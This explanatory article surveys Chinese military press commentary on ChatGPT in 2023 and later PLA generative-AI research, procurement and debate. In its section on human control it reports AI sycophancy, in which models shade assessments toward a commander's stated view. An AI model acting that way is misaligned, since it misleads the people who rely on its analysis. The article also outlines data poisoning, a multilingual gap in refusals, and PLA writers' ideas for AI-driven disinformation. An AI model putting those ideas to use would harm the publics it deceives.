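# Chinese military press commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

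## The military press and its 2023 articles on ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, the newspapers and websites of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, published at least thirteen signed articles on ChatGPT and related AI. Most of the writers whose posts are known taught or did research at military academies. Some wanted the army to use such software for intelligence work, command and training. Others thought it was not ready, or warned that American chatbots would spread American values among Chinese users. Journalists and defence analysts abroad soon translated parts of the articles and searched them for signs of how the PLA planned to use AI.

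ChatGPT is a chatbot that gives coherent answers to questions typed in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022, according to *Generative AI and Military Applications*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA. Within about two months it had 100 million monthly users. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. "Generative AI" is the broader term for systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code in this way.

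OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, so Gordon (2023), writing from Hong Kong in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'*, could not try it. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, said there were ways around the restriction. It also cited a Nikkei Asia report that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Alibaba not to provide access. The PLA's commentators were therefore writing about a foreign product that most of their readers had probably never used.

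The military press also took up ChatGPT later than civilians did. On 24 February 2023 a Reuters journalist asked about ChatGPT at a government press conference. Chen Jiachang, a director-general at the Ministry of Science and Technology, saw "vast possibilities" for it in many sectors, and the minister, Wang Zhigang, spoke about ethical rules, according to Pekingnology's translation. The search company Baidu had already promised a Chinese rival, Ernie Bot, which it presented in March, according to Taiwan's defence research institute INDSR. The first military article of 2023 in the list below came out on 2 March, six days after the press conference.

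### PLA Daily and its theory pages

PLA Daily (解放军报), first published on 1 January 1956, is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which heads the Chinese armed forces. The Commission's Political Work Department supervises it. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile from a project that classifies state media worldwide, finds no independent board, charter or outside regulator that could overrule the military's political authorities. The newspaper describes itself as the Party's mouthpiece in the armed forces. When Xi Jinping visited its offices in December 2015, he said the army paper has "Party" for its surname, according to a Xinhua report reprinted in the local newspaper Xinyang Daily (2015).

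The newspaper's content reflects that control. *Original Source*, a short entry on PLA Daily by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the newspaper closely follows the line of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. On 28 August 2020, PLA Daily's front page carried a long article on Xi's Tibet policy, which included villagers' incomes and had the Party's kindness as its theme. State Media Monitor reports that, by the newspaper's own count, PLA Daily ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles in 2025 on Xi's thinking and the Party's political and military agenda.

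Most readers of PLA Daily are serving soldiers and members of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, although the public has been able to buy the newspaper since 1987. These details come from the English translator of Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with humans. Military rules require a subscription for every squad, the smallest unit in the army, so the circulation reveals little about demand. Irene Zhang (2023) writes in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*, for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that Chinese civilians seldom read the military press unless an article goes viral, but that the PLA uses it as training and educational material. Xinhua's figure of 360 million users, given at the newspaper's seventieth anniversary, is consistent with Zhang's account because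 it covers all 91 online outlets of the PLA News Communication Centre, which has included PLA Daily since 2018.

Editors check everything, including signed theory articles, for agreement with military and Party positions. An editorial gives the institution's own view. Between 1967 and 1978, the most important editorials, which PLA Daily published jointly with the People's Daily and the journal Red Flag, counted as the Party's most authoritative statements. A theory article gives the view of the people who signed it.

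Rong and Hu's article is typical of the form, which is not used to issue orders. It ran on page 7, in the Military Forum section, under Xi's slogan that soldiers should study military affairs, war and fighting. It was part of a standing column, "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", which had reached more than 70 instalments by April 2023. An editor's note introduced the question, and Ye Chaoyang commented on it in an afterword. Much of the article itself consists of questions, including whether such AI would make war disappear and whether anyone could give it the authority to fire. Rong and Hu set out what "some scholars" think and leave several of the questions open.

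When an argument appears on the theory page of a military newspaper, it is one that officers may make in public. Its publication doesn't show that the Central Military Commission has adopted it, and in 2023 the military press published enthusiasts and doubters within weeks of each other. Orders reach units through the chain of command, and doctrine has its own documents. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) mentions one of these, the PLA's Joint Operations Outline, which has been in trial use since 2020. Books from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, fall somewhere between doctrine and newspaper articles in authority, and foreign scholars read its *Science of Military Strategy* closely.

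### Three other outlets

Three names besides PLA Daily appear in the footnotes. English-language coverage often attributes everything from the Chinese military press to PLA Daily, which can mislead.

China National Defense News (中国国防报) is a separate newspaper from the same publishing house, with its own serial number. It focuses more on local defence administration. Its front page on 19 March 2021 reported that staff of the Inner Mongolia Military District could now see new films without leaving the compound, and that the district would issue tactical vests and command tents to its local offices.

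Jun Zhengping, which looks like a personal name, is a brand the PLA's publications use to address the general public on social media. Columnists for Jun Zhengping Studio write more polemically than the lecturers who write for the theory page.

China Military Online (中国军网, 81.cn) is a website of the News Communication Centre. It carries PLA Daily and also republishes articles from elsewhere, so an 81.cn address does not prove that an article appeared in the newspaper. Readers have to check the source line under the headline. For example, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战* ("Using AI well to add combat power"), by Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng (2026), is credited to both the site and PLA Daily. It describes a Rocket Force brigade that trains against a simulated enemy and uses software to analyse each team's weaknesses. Below the report is a short signed comment by Zhang Kejin urging soldiers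 to master AI. Almost all of the 2023 articles are opinion, like Zhang's comment, rather than reports of what units do.

### Intelligentized and cognitive warfare

Two terms recur in the articles, and both are older than ChatGPT. "Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for war in which AI is central. It is the last of three stages. In the first, mechanized war, armies use matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. The second, informatized war, which Chinese strategists debated intensively from the early 2010s, adds information technology. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida 2020), a Japanese study of how the PLA sees the military impact of AI, summarizes PLA writing on the third stage. PLA theorists already expected commanders and machines to reach decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. They also expected drones to do most of the fighting at the front,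 while people moved to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns.

The PLA authors whom Iida read also expected the battlefield to spread into a "virtual space" that includes the minds of national leaders and commanders. Chinese military writers call this the cognitive domain. Cognitive warfare is the effort to change what an adversary's leaders, soldiers or public perceive, believe and decide. ChatGPT had an obvious use in such warfare because it can write fluent text on any subject, and several of the 2023 authors immediately discussed it in those terms.

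### The articles of spring 2023

| Date | Author | Post, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2022 | Zhang Zhiwei | Lecturer, PLA Nanjing Political College |
| 2 March 2023 | Li Jiajun | – |
| 21 March | Hu Xiaofeng | Professor, College of Joint Operations, National Defense University |
| 21 March | Hu Yushan | – |
| 21 March | Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong, Jiang Rilie | Researchers, National University of Defense Technology |
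| 4 April | Chen Dongheng, Xu Yan | Political Work Research Institute, Academy of Military Sciences |
| 7 April | Jia Lili, Yue Fan | – |
| 11 April | Shen Bilong | – |
| 13 April | Mao Weihao | Lecturer, Army Command College, Nanjing |
| 14 April | Shen Zhengzheng, Shu Zhe | – |
| 14 April | Wang Wenbo | Opinion columnist, Jun Zhengping Studio |
| 18 April | Zhang Guangsheng, Tian Ling | – |
| 9 May | Wang Ligong, He Bing | – |
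| 23 May | Zeng Zilin | – |

Zhang Zhiwei's PLA Daily article on what generative AI offers to "initiators of military action" preceded the 2023 articles, appearing eight days after ChatGPT's release. That left little time to write an article and get it through review, so he may well have had earlier systems in mind. Seven of the thirteen articles from 2023 appeared from 4 to 18 April.

PLA Daily published the articles by Huang and his colleagues, by Chen and Xu, by Mao, and by Wang Ligong and He. Wang Wenbo's column for Jun Zhengping Studio, unlike the other four, responded to news that the US Central Intelligence Agency would use ChatGPT-like tools. Irene Zhang translated extracts from all five articles in May 2023, and many readers outside China know the articles only through those extracts. She chose passages on cognitive warfare, which makes the writers look more focused on that subject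 than the full list would.

Apart from Wang Wenbo, every author in the table with a known post worked at a military school or research institute. None of them is on record as commanding a unit or buying equipment. One would expect teachers and researchers to write for a theory page, since publishing there is part of their work.

Hu Xiaofeng is the most authoritative among them. He was a major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and taught at the National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which Hu co-wrote two years later, adds that Xi personally signed an order commending him and that his recorded lectures on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform by 2020. An article by Hu deserves more attention than one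 by an unknown lecturer, though it is still a signed article.

The table covers one spring, but similar articles appeared later. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on the timing and momentum of military AI, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances force changes in the way armies fight, often against the will of their commanders. Hu Xiaofeng had used the same quotation in 2023. In November 2026, PLA Daily published *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026), on how AI could help turn military theory into practice.

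### The "first public discussion"

Mao Weihao's article of 13 April became the best known of the series, partly because the South China Morning Post mistakenly described it as the Chinese armed forces' first public discussion of OpenAI's technology. The claim appeared in Zhang Tong's report, *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, and a photo caption repeated it.

The dates rule out the claim that Mao's article came first. Li Jiajun had opened the series exactly six weeks earlier, and six more articles followed before Mao's. Some are weaker counterexamples than others. The extracts from Huang and his colleagues, for instance, deal with algorithms that profile people and recommend content to them, and do not mention ChatGPT. But Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan's article is enough by itself to disprove the claim. It appeared in the same newspaper nine days before Mao's, and the passages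 that Irene Zhang translated discuss ChatGPT and OpenAI by name, including the share of Chinese text in the training data. The claim would still be false if "discussed the use" meant military use only, since the article's subject was generative AI as a tool of cognitive attack and defence.

The error affects how readers interpret Mao's article. Mao was a college lecturer joining a discussion that researchers at the PLA's leading institutes had already begun, so the article's timing does not suggest a decision from above to announce an interest in ChatGPT. It might have suggested one if the armed forces had said nothing on the subject until their official newspaper ran the article in mid-April.

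## Proposed uses in intelligence, command and training, and the case for waiting

Mao Weihao proposed two uses for ChatGPT in military intelligence. In peacetime, it would sort internet data for analysts, who face far more than they can read, and pick out valuable items they might miss. In wartime, it would combine large numbers of battlefield reports into one account of the situation. Intelligence staff would have less work, and operational planners would have a better basis for their plans. This summary of Mao's article comes from *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by Insikt Group, the research division of the American security company Recorded Future.

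In the passage that Irene Zhang translated, Mao cites a 2020 RAND report on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the American plan to connect the sensors and forces of every service. RAND's researchers thought that software for processing ordinary language could extract intelligence from speech and text and send it to squad commanders or even individual soldiers. Mao reasoned that the US military wanted the technology behind ChatGPT, so the PLA should study it too. But the RAND report discussed possible applications and predated ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is evidence only of American interest.

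Other writers proposed uses in other headquarters work besides intelligence. Hu Yushan wanted software that could draft plans from commanders' stated needs and forecast demand for supplies. For training, Shen Bilong proposed letting officers build combat simulations by describing them in plain language, without waiting for specialists to set up each scenario. Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling stressed easier communication between people and machines, which all the other proposals rely on. An officer who can type a question doesn't have to learn a query language.

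Hu Xiaofeng, the wargaming specialist and the most senior of the writers, partly agreed with the advocates. He expected software like ChatGPT to help with data analysis and decision support, and thought processing battlefield information in bulk could greatly improve commanders' decisions.

The proposals are most persuasive for the office work of a headquarters, where much of the staff's work is reading reports, summarizing them and writing plans. A language model could draft the summaries and plans without any new weapon, and an officer would still approve them. The case depends on whether checking a draft takes much less time than writing one. It often does in an office, but during a battle the officer may have no quick way to find out whether the draft is right.

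### From raw reports to a draft plan

The difficulty would arise, for example, if a brigade had to hold a river crossing until noon and its headquarters used a language model in the ways Mao and Hu Yushan suggested.

1. At 06:00 a drone operator reports ten armoured vehicles near the bridge. At 06:40 a patrol reports "about ten vehicles, possibly tanks" on the road to the south. Either report could be mistaken, and the enemy could have placed decoys.
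2. The model extracts a time, a place and a number from each message. Here it can garble a map reference, or lose the word "possibly".
3. The model merges the reports. The patrol may have seen the same vehicles as the drone operator. If the model counts them twice, the commander's screen shows twenty.
4. The commander types in the task, and the model drafts a plan. It may fill a gap with an invented detail, such as a ford that doesn't exist, or rely on old information. Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing raised the problem of old information in the military press in August 2024. By Haver's account, they compared large models to encyclopedias that hold only their training data, and argued that the models can't replace up-to-date intelligence.
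5. The model forecasts supplies. At two missiles per vehicle, it asks for forty when the brigade needs twenty. The trucks carrying the surplus are then unavailable to another unit.

The plan may read well despite the double count. To catch it, someone has to compare the two original messages, which is the work the software was meant to save. Small error rates also compound across the five steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time.

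### The objections

Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe published their doubts on 14 April 2023, the day after Mao's article. They listed four obstacles: scarce combat data, poor data labelling, the cost of computing, and a "black box" that users cannot trust because they cannot see how it reaches an answer. They concluded that full military use was "relatively far away".

Scarce data are a particular problem for the PLA, which last fought a large war in 1979. Exercises produce data, but not about actual combat. Secrecy restricts the supply further. Haver reports that Tang Shanhong and other researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in November 2023 that state secrets and sensitive intelligence were difficult to use for training models. This objection is much stronger against Hu Yushan's draft plans than against Mao's peacetime assistant, because a model that summarizes foreign news can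 learn from plentiful ordinary text.

Mao's assistant is more exposed to poisoned training data, the danger Zeng Zilin raised in May. An adversary who knows that the PLA collects text from the internet can plant false material where the collectors will find it. The model then learns the falsehoods, and its users may not notice until they ask about that subject. Tang and colleagues worried that a competitor could use generative AI to write fake technical documents for Chinese analysts to find, a simpler tactic that works even when the model's training data is clean.

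Jia Lili and Yue Fan cited the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, too many people and institutions depend on it for change to be easy. For an army, dependence could mean staff officers who no longer know how to build a picture of the battlefield by hand. The dilemma supports small trials that the army can easily abandon more than it supports a general delay, because an army that doesn't use the software learns little about how it fails.

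Hu Xiaofeng's condition was that humans keep control. Few of the advocates would have disagreed, since they described software that would assist people and produce drafts. According to Zhang Tong's report, Mao also discussed AI's weaknesses and thought human innovation could give an army an edge over it. The two camps differed mainly over how soon the software would be good enough and how much checking it would need.

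### What Chinese military researchers built

Some researchers soon tried to build what Mao had described, and they agreed with the sceptics about ordinary chatbots. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wrote that existing models "hallucinate", or produce fluent but false statements, so badly that analysts could not use them directly for military open-source intelligence. The team came from two civilian universities and two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet, used them to further train LLaMA-13B, a model from the American company Meta, and called the result ChatBIT.

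ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also derived from Llama, on every measure the team used. These measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They are a poor test of truth, since "The brigade has 400 tanks" shares four of its five words with "The brigade has 40 tanks". The results therefore show that further training brought the model's wording closer to the expected answers, but not that it cured the hallucinations the team set out to fix, or that an analyst does better with ChatBIT than without it.

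Researchers at the Academy's information centre were just as ambivalent about using such tools in command. In *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) traced how information moves through a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They thought tools like ChatGPT could improve the picture of the battlefield and the decisions based on it, but warned that the tools' limitations could have catastrophic consequences.

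The most ambitious design that Haver found is a patent from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state arms maker NORINCO. Its engineers applied in October 2024, and the patent office approved it in May 2025. They start with ChatGLM, an open Chinese model, and train it further on agents' reports, intercepted signals, maps, satellite images, technical data on weapons, and open sources. Military specialists check and add to part of the training material. The system also gives the model recent facts from a separate store of intelligence that it updates in real time, which is a sensible way to deal with old information. It uses ready-made prompts to have the model find intelligence gaps or help a commander plan the next move.

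The engineers say their system can support every stage of intelligence work, but a patent doesn't certify that an invention works in war. The PLA's own applications from 2024 are more modest. Of the five that Haver lists, four deal with text: writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, summarizing open sources, and extracting events from documents. The fifth is for processing satellite imagery. Haver was looking for intelligence uses, so the list can't show how much work went into drafting battle plans.

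Chinese simulation researchers have since taken up Shen Bilong's idea too, proposing to use language models to split a written scenario into parts and match each part to stored simulation data.

### What the PLA bought

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, most of them from late 2023 onward. Only three were likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence. In April 2025 a military or defence-industry body sought a large model to analyse internet data, answer questions and write reports, a use close to Mao's peacetime assistant. Another buyer wanted a system to spot early signs of infectious disease in online data. The third, a shipbuilding institute, wanted tools to prepare scientific and technical intelligence for a model. Fifteen more projects may have had similar purposes, but the documents were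 too vague to tell.

Adoption of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's family of models, was much faster. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first procurement document to mention the company dates from February. By late May Haver had counted more than 150 references, including repeated references to the same documents. Haver concluded that the PLA had "very likely" adopted the models rapidly, but the records don't show whether it used them for intelligence. The evidence for that use comes from a seller, the software company TRS, which listed "multiple defense departments", the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the customers for its open-source intelligence model, built on DeepSeek. Haver did not test such companies' technical claims, and warned that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

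Procurement documents suggest that the PLA was experimenting with AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some resemble proposals in the newspaper articles of spring 2023. One was for software that matches intelligence from several sources by the target's location, and another was for help with planning responses to major events. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The requests cover all kinds of AI, not just generative AI, and the study includes only unclassified ones. They also don't show whether suppliers delivered or whether soldiers used the products. Still, short, inexpensive trials are roughly what the Collingridge dilemma calls for, and they are hard to reconcile with either a rush to full adoption or a decision to wait.

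By late 2026 there was more evidence of use, though much of it still concerned requests. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news item from the website ChinaTechNews. The committees also cited records in which the PLA sought servers able to run these models for a command system. The PLA was also interested in uses further from combat, such as writing medical records and developing software on isolated networks. The command servers bear most directly on Hu Yushan's proposal, but the cited records show only that the PLA sought them.

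The vendor DataExa presented its Tianji military model in 2023 and claims the model serves more than 70 military purposes. In March 2026 it launched MilClaw, a military version of a program that carries out tasks on its own, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*.

### How well the systems work

Published results come almost entirely from the people who built the systems. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues, describes a command model they developed at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police. In their own trials, the model had advantages in understanding military language for particular tasks and in handling more than one kind of input. These results support Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling's hope for easier communication, at least in a laboratory, but they don't show whether tired officers with bad radio links would find it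 easier.

In a simulated amphibious assault, an AI assistant reached decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders and was more than 90% accurate at identifying relevant information, according to The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*. The headline conflates the two results. The accuracy figure measures how well the assistant found information, and a system can find the right information quickly and still choose a bad plan. A simulation also leaves out much of what worried Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe, because its designers decide in advance what the enemy can do and what the data look like.

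A January 2024 episode is a reason to be careful with such reports. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* described a military AI that passed battlefield data to commercial chatbots, including Baidu's. Baidu denied any partnership and said that if the researchers had used its model, they had used the public version. Its shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Pekingnology checked the Chinese paper behind the story and found no link between the company and the PLA. The researchers worked at a military university, but they had only typed prompts into publicly available chatbots.

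Nobody outside China can say how well the PLA's systems perform. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure even how far the PLA has brought AI into its forces. Xi Jinping evidently wants more testing, since in July 2026 he told a Politburo study session to build an "intelligent military system" and called for rigorous, combat-oriented tests (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

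### Human control and AI that agrees too readily

The 2023 debate continued into the autumn of 2026. On 1 October the People's Daily website carried PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), which argues that technical superiority doesn't turn into fighting power by itself, and that firearms, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only together with new organization, tactics and command. A month later the site carried PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理*, on how AI strengthens every stage of an operation. Doubts have also spread beyond a few lecturers. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognize major obstacles.

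Hu Xiaofeng's condition, that humans keep control, has become a standard line. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched PLA Daily by keyword and found 45 articles in 2018 that gave the human commander the final decision over AI, and 153 in 2025. But articles on AI in command roughly tripled over the same period, which explains most of the increase. Some officers want to go further than the newspaper. According to the Ukrainian website InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal China Military Science in August 2026 that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, whereas Hu Yushan had asked only for a draft.

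Keeping a human in charge also gives less protection than the writers of 2023 assumed. On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily warned about AI "sycophancy", a model's tendency to give answers that suit its user's opinions even when the facts contradict them. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" to command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. Chatbots are sycophantic partly because developers train them towards answers that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

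Suppose the commander at the river crossing is sure that the enemy will attack over the bridge and says so when asking for an assessment. A sycophantic model will give more weight to sightings near the bridge and less to a report of boats upstream. The commander then approves a plan that seems to rest on independent analysis but mostly repeats the commander's guess. This meets Hu Xiaofeng's requirement that a human make the decision, but it doesn't prevent the error.

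The concern also exists outside China. Jonathan Kwik had examined the same problem a year earlier in the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), and recommended better design and better training for the people who use such systems. Training could be as simple as teaching officers to ask for an assessment before they reveal what they think. This may be difficult in a headquarters where subordinates already know what the commander wants to hear.

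Lim points out that officers who fear punishment may also corrupt the data by exaggerating their units' readiness, and that decision-support software would then work from their false reports. The danger is smaller for systems that use mainly sensor data, such as those that track submarines. The Central Military Commission knows about the false reports, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against fabricated training results. PLA Daily published 9 articles about training data in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026, but Lim found none that connects the quality of the data with the pressure on officers to misreport.

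## Cognitive warfare, disinformation and dependence on American models

Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan were less interested in whether a chatbot's answers were correct than in who had shaped them. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony to a US congressional commission by RAND researcher Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), translates the title of their PLA Daily article as "Generative AI: A New Weapon for Cognitive Confrontation". Chen had written about "command of cognition" in the same newspaper in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT fitted a theory Chen already held.

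### How a chatbot might spread American values

In the passages that Irene Zhang translated, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model's developers choose its training data, and in this way they control the stance of its answers.
2. OpenAI worked mostly on English. Chinese made up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's training text, so the chatbot's cultural leanings are obvious.
3. Users treat the chatbot as an assistant or even a confidant, and come to trust it.
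4. Its answers therefore draw them towards American political values without their noticing.

Chen and Xu describe four mechanisms behind the last step. The first is habit. They argue that American companies offered early internet services and operating systems cheaply or free until people depended on them, and ChatGPT also has a free version. The second is the spread of values through information, such as slanted data that appears neutral. The third, which they call "thinking entrapment", exploits people's wish for comfort and novelty. A pleasant chatbot meets an emotional need, and its users slip into narrow, superficial thinking. The fourth is a chatbot's ability to supply "standard answers". They say the United States used its control of the internet and of international payments to suppress views it disliked, and could build its values into AI in the same way.

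Of the four, "standard answers" depends most on what was new about chatbots. Films and social media can also form habits and carry values. A search engine returns links that may disagree with each other, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer, which is all users see unless they look further.

An April 2023 article co-written by a researcher at a state-owned defence electronics institute reported that Chinese experts had asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 originated, and it answered "China". Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the answer accurate but lists it among the outputs that caused political difficulty. The worry about foreign values thus extended to facts that the Party preferred not to see published.

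Chen and Xu wanted China to protect its data and develop its own strategic information systems so that it would gain a stronger voice. If whoever builds a model controls its stance, a Chinese model would shift that control from OpenAI to a Chinese company and the officials who regulate its output. That would not help a user who wants a chatbot without anyone's politics. The danger was also smaller in China than the article implies, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there and few people could form the habit of using it.

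### Checking the 0.1% figure

The figure is genuine, but it describes GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) cites OpenAI's published language statistics for GPT-3 and reports about 181 billion English words, or 93% of the dataset. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer breakdown of 92.65% English, 1.82% French and 0.10% Chinese. At that share, the dataset contained roughly 200 million words of Chinese and more than 900 times as much English. OpenAI released no such breakdown for ChatGPT, so the 2023 paper uses GPT-3's only as a reference.

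The figure was a reasonable guess about ChatGPT in early 2023. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates what text OpenAI used to build its tokenizers, the components that cut text into pieces for a model. Languages other than English made up 3.2% of that text for GPT-3.5, the family behind the first ChatGPT, and 39.0% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, although Chinese was not among the eight most common for GPT-4o. A tokenizer's data can differ from the model's, but a change this large suggests that the figure went out of date soon after Chen and Xu used it.

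It is harder to infer American values from a small share of Chinese text. The most direct result is ignorance, which can produce mistakes that serve no American interest. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis by Pierson and Wang, reports that when researchers in Beijing tested the early ChatGPT, it described the basketball player Yao Ming, a man, as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States.

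The scarcity of Chinese training text may even have weakened OpenAI's control over ChatGPT's answers in Chinese. Wang, Tu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,800 test prompts in each of ten languages and found that 1.0% of its responses were unsafe in English and 8.1% in Chinese. When they asked it to play a rich man's arrogant son mocking the poor, it refused in English and agreed in Chinese. OpenAI had trained it to refuse such requests, but the training carried over poorly to Chinese. The prompts tested safety rather than politics, but the results are evidence against the idea that a developer can simply dictate what Chinese users read.

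Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun tested ChatGPT for political slant more directly in an experiment published in 2024, which Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025) describe in a Chinese journal article on generative AI and international security. Zeng and Mao gave ChatGPT summaries of 173 American foreign policy actions from 1950 to 2024, including sanctions, UN vetoes and military interventions. They asked it to summarize each action and explain the motives, then compared the emotional tone of its text with that of the original summaries. ChatGPT made the American actions look more legitimate and America's opponents look worse.

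This is better evidence for Chen and Xu's argument than the language statistics are. But a question about motives tends to elicit the reasons a government gave for its own conduct, which are usually flattering. Asking the same questions about Russian or Chinese interventions would help show whether ChatGPT favors America or tends to repeat official explanations. The experiment also measured only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether readers changed their minds.

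### The "generation gap"

Wang Wenbo's column of 14 April cited the fighting with Japanese troops at Lugou Bridge, near Beijing, which began a full-scale war in July 1937. Wang blamed China's weakness partly on its having missed the age of steam engines, internal combustion engines and generators. Wang concluded that once a "generation gap" in technology opens between countries, the one that lags behind will inevitably "be beaten".

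Wang saw evidence of hostile intent in the CIA's announcement that it would use tools like ChatGPT for intelligence work. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's head of AI, had said the CIA needed to keep up with China, Russia and Iran. Wang dismissed this as an excuse and predicted fakes and "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that Beijing accuses Washington of stirring up. But each side was citing the other's interest in such tools to justify its own, and intelligence work includes the kind of sorting and summarizing that Mao Weihao had proposed for the PLA the day before.

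The gap was real in 2023. The researchers who reported the COVID-19 answer also wrote that domestic experts put Chinese companies two to three years behind ChatGPT and the military industry far behind the civilian companies. The word "inevitably" is harder to defend. Japan had the better-equipped army in 1937 but had not conquered China by the time it surrendered in 1945.

AI software also spreads faster than heavy industry did. PLA researchers could train a free American model further, and DeepSeek released R1 only 21 months after Wang's column. Wang's analogy fits advanced chips better, because their factories take years to build. Pierson and Wang now describe China as an exporter of AI models that wants its own data to influence the world's chatbots, which is what Chen and Xu feared from the United States.

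Wang's example of Western manipulation is false. The column says that Reuters "released" thirty deepfake videos (AI-made footage that passes as real) during the 2019 tension between India and Pakistan. Reuters had actually identified and reported on thirty deepfakes, as Irene Zhang pointed out in a note to her translation. The Chinese verbs for "release" (发布) and "discover" (发现) differ by one character.

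Other Chinese outlets had used the right verb, and Zhang suspects that Wang changed it deliberately. It may have been a slip, but Wang also blamed the supposed release for inflaming both countries and escalating the crisis, which a wrong character would not explain. The true story supports the narrower point that fakes circulate when two armed countries are close to war, but the Western news agency was exposing those fakes.

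### Ideas for attack

Mao Weihao wrote that, besides assisting intelligence work, ChatGPT could quickly analyse public sentiment in another country and produce false statements to disturb it. Mao argued that such operations might damage a government's image, divide a society or even bring the government down, and so achieve Sun Tzu's ideal of subduing the enemy without fighting. Zhang Tong reported that Mao also saw the software as a tool for planning cognitive warfare. Analysing sentiment is close to summarizing, which language models do well. The claim that they could help overthrow a government is much larger, and Mao's argument for it, in translation, rests on how fast opinions and emotions spread in a digital society.

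Wang Ligong and He Bing proposed five approaches in PLA Daily on 9 May:

- "Quick" means speaking first, since first impressions last, and leaving the opponent to respond.
- "Soft" means learning how the audience thinks, and preaching less.
- "Confusion" means mixing truth with falsehood so that the enemy struggles to check either.
- "Innovation" means using new technology to profile people and send them material that suits them.
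- "Cleverness" means taking an indirect route when a direct message would fail.

Wang and He mention ChatGPT only under "innovation", where the technologies they list are big data, cloud computing, the Internet of Things and blockchain. Following the advice under the other four headings does not require digital technology. Generative AI might help most with "soft". Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that the PLA has long complained about its poor foreign-language skills and weak understanding of other cultures, and expects the technology to improve both.

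The profiling algorithms that Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie describe collect data about people, label them, group similar people together and choose what each group sees. They then update each profile according to what the person does next. Social media companies were using such recommendation systems long before ChatGPT. Jiang had co-written a PLA Daily article on "precision strikes" in the cognitive domain five days earlier, so that interest was not new either. The three researchers attribute several of the ideas to "foreign militaries", so it is unclear whether they were describing an enemy's methods or proposing their own.

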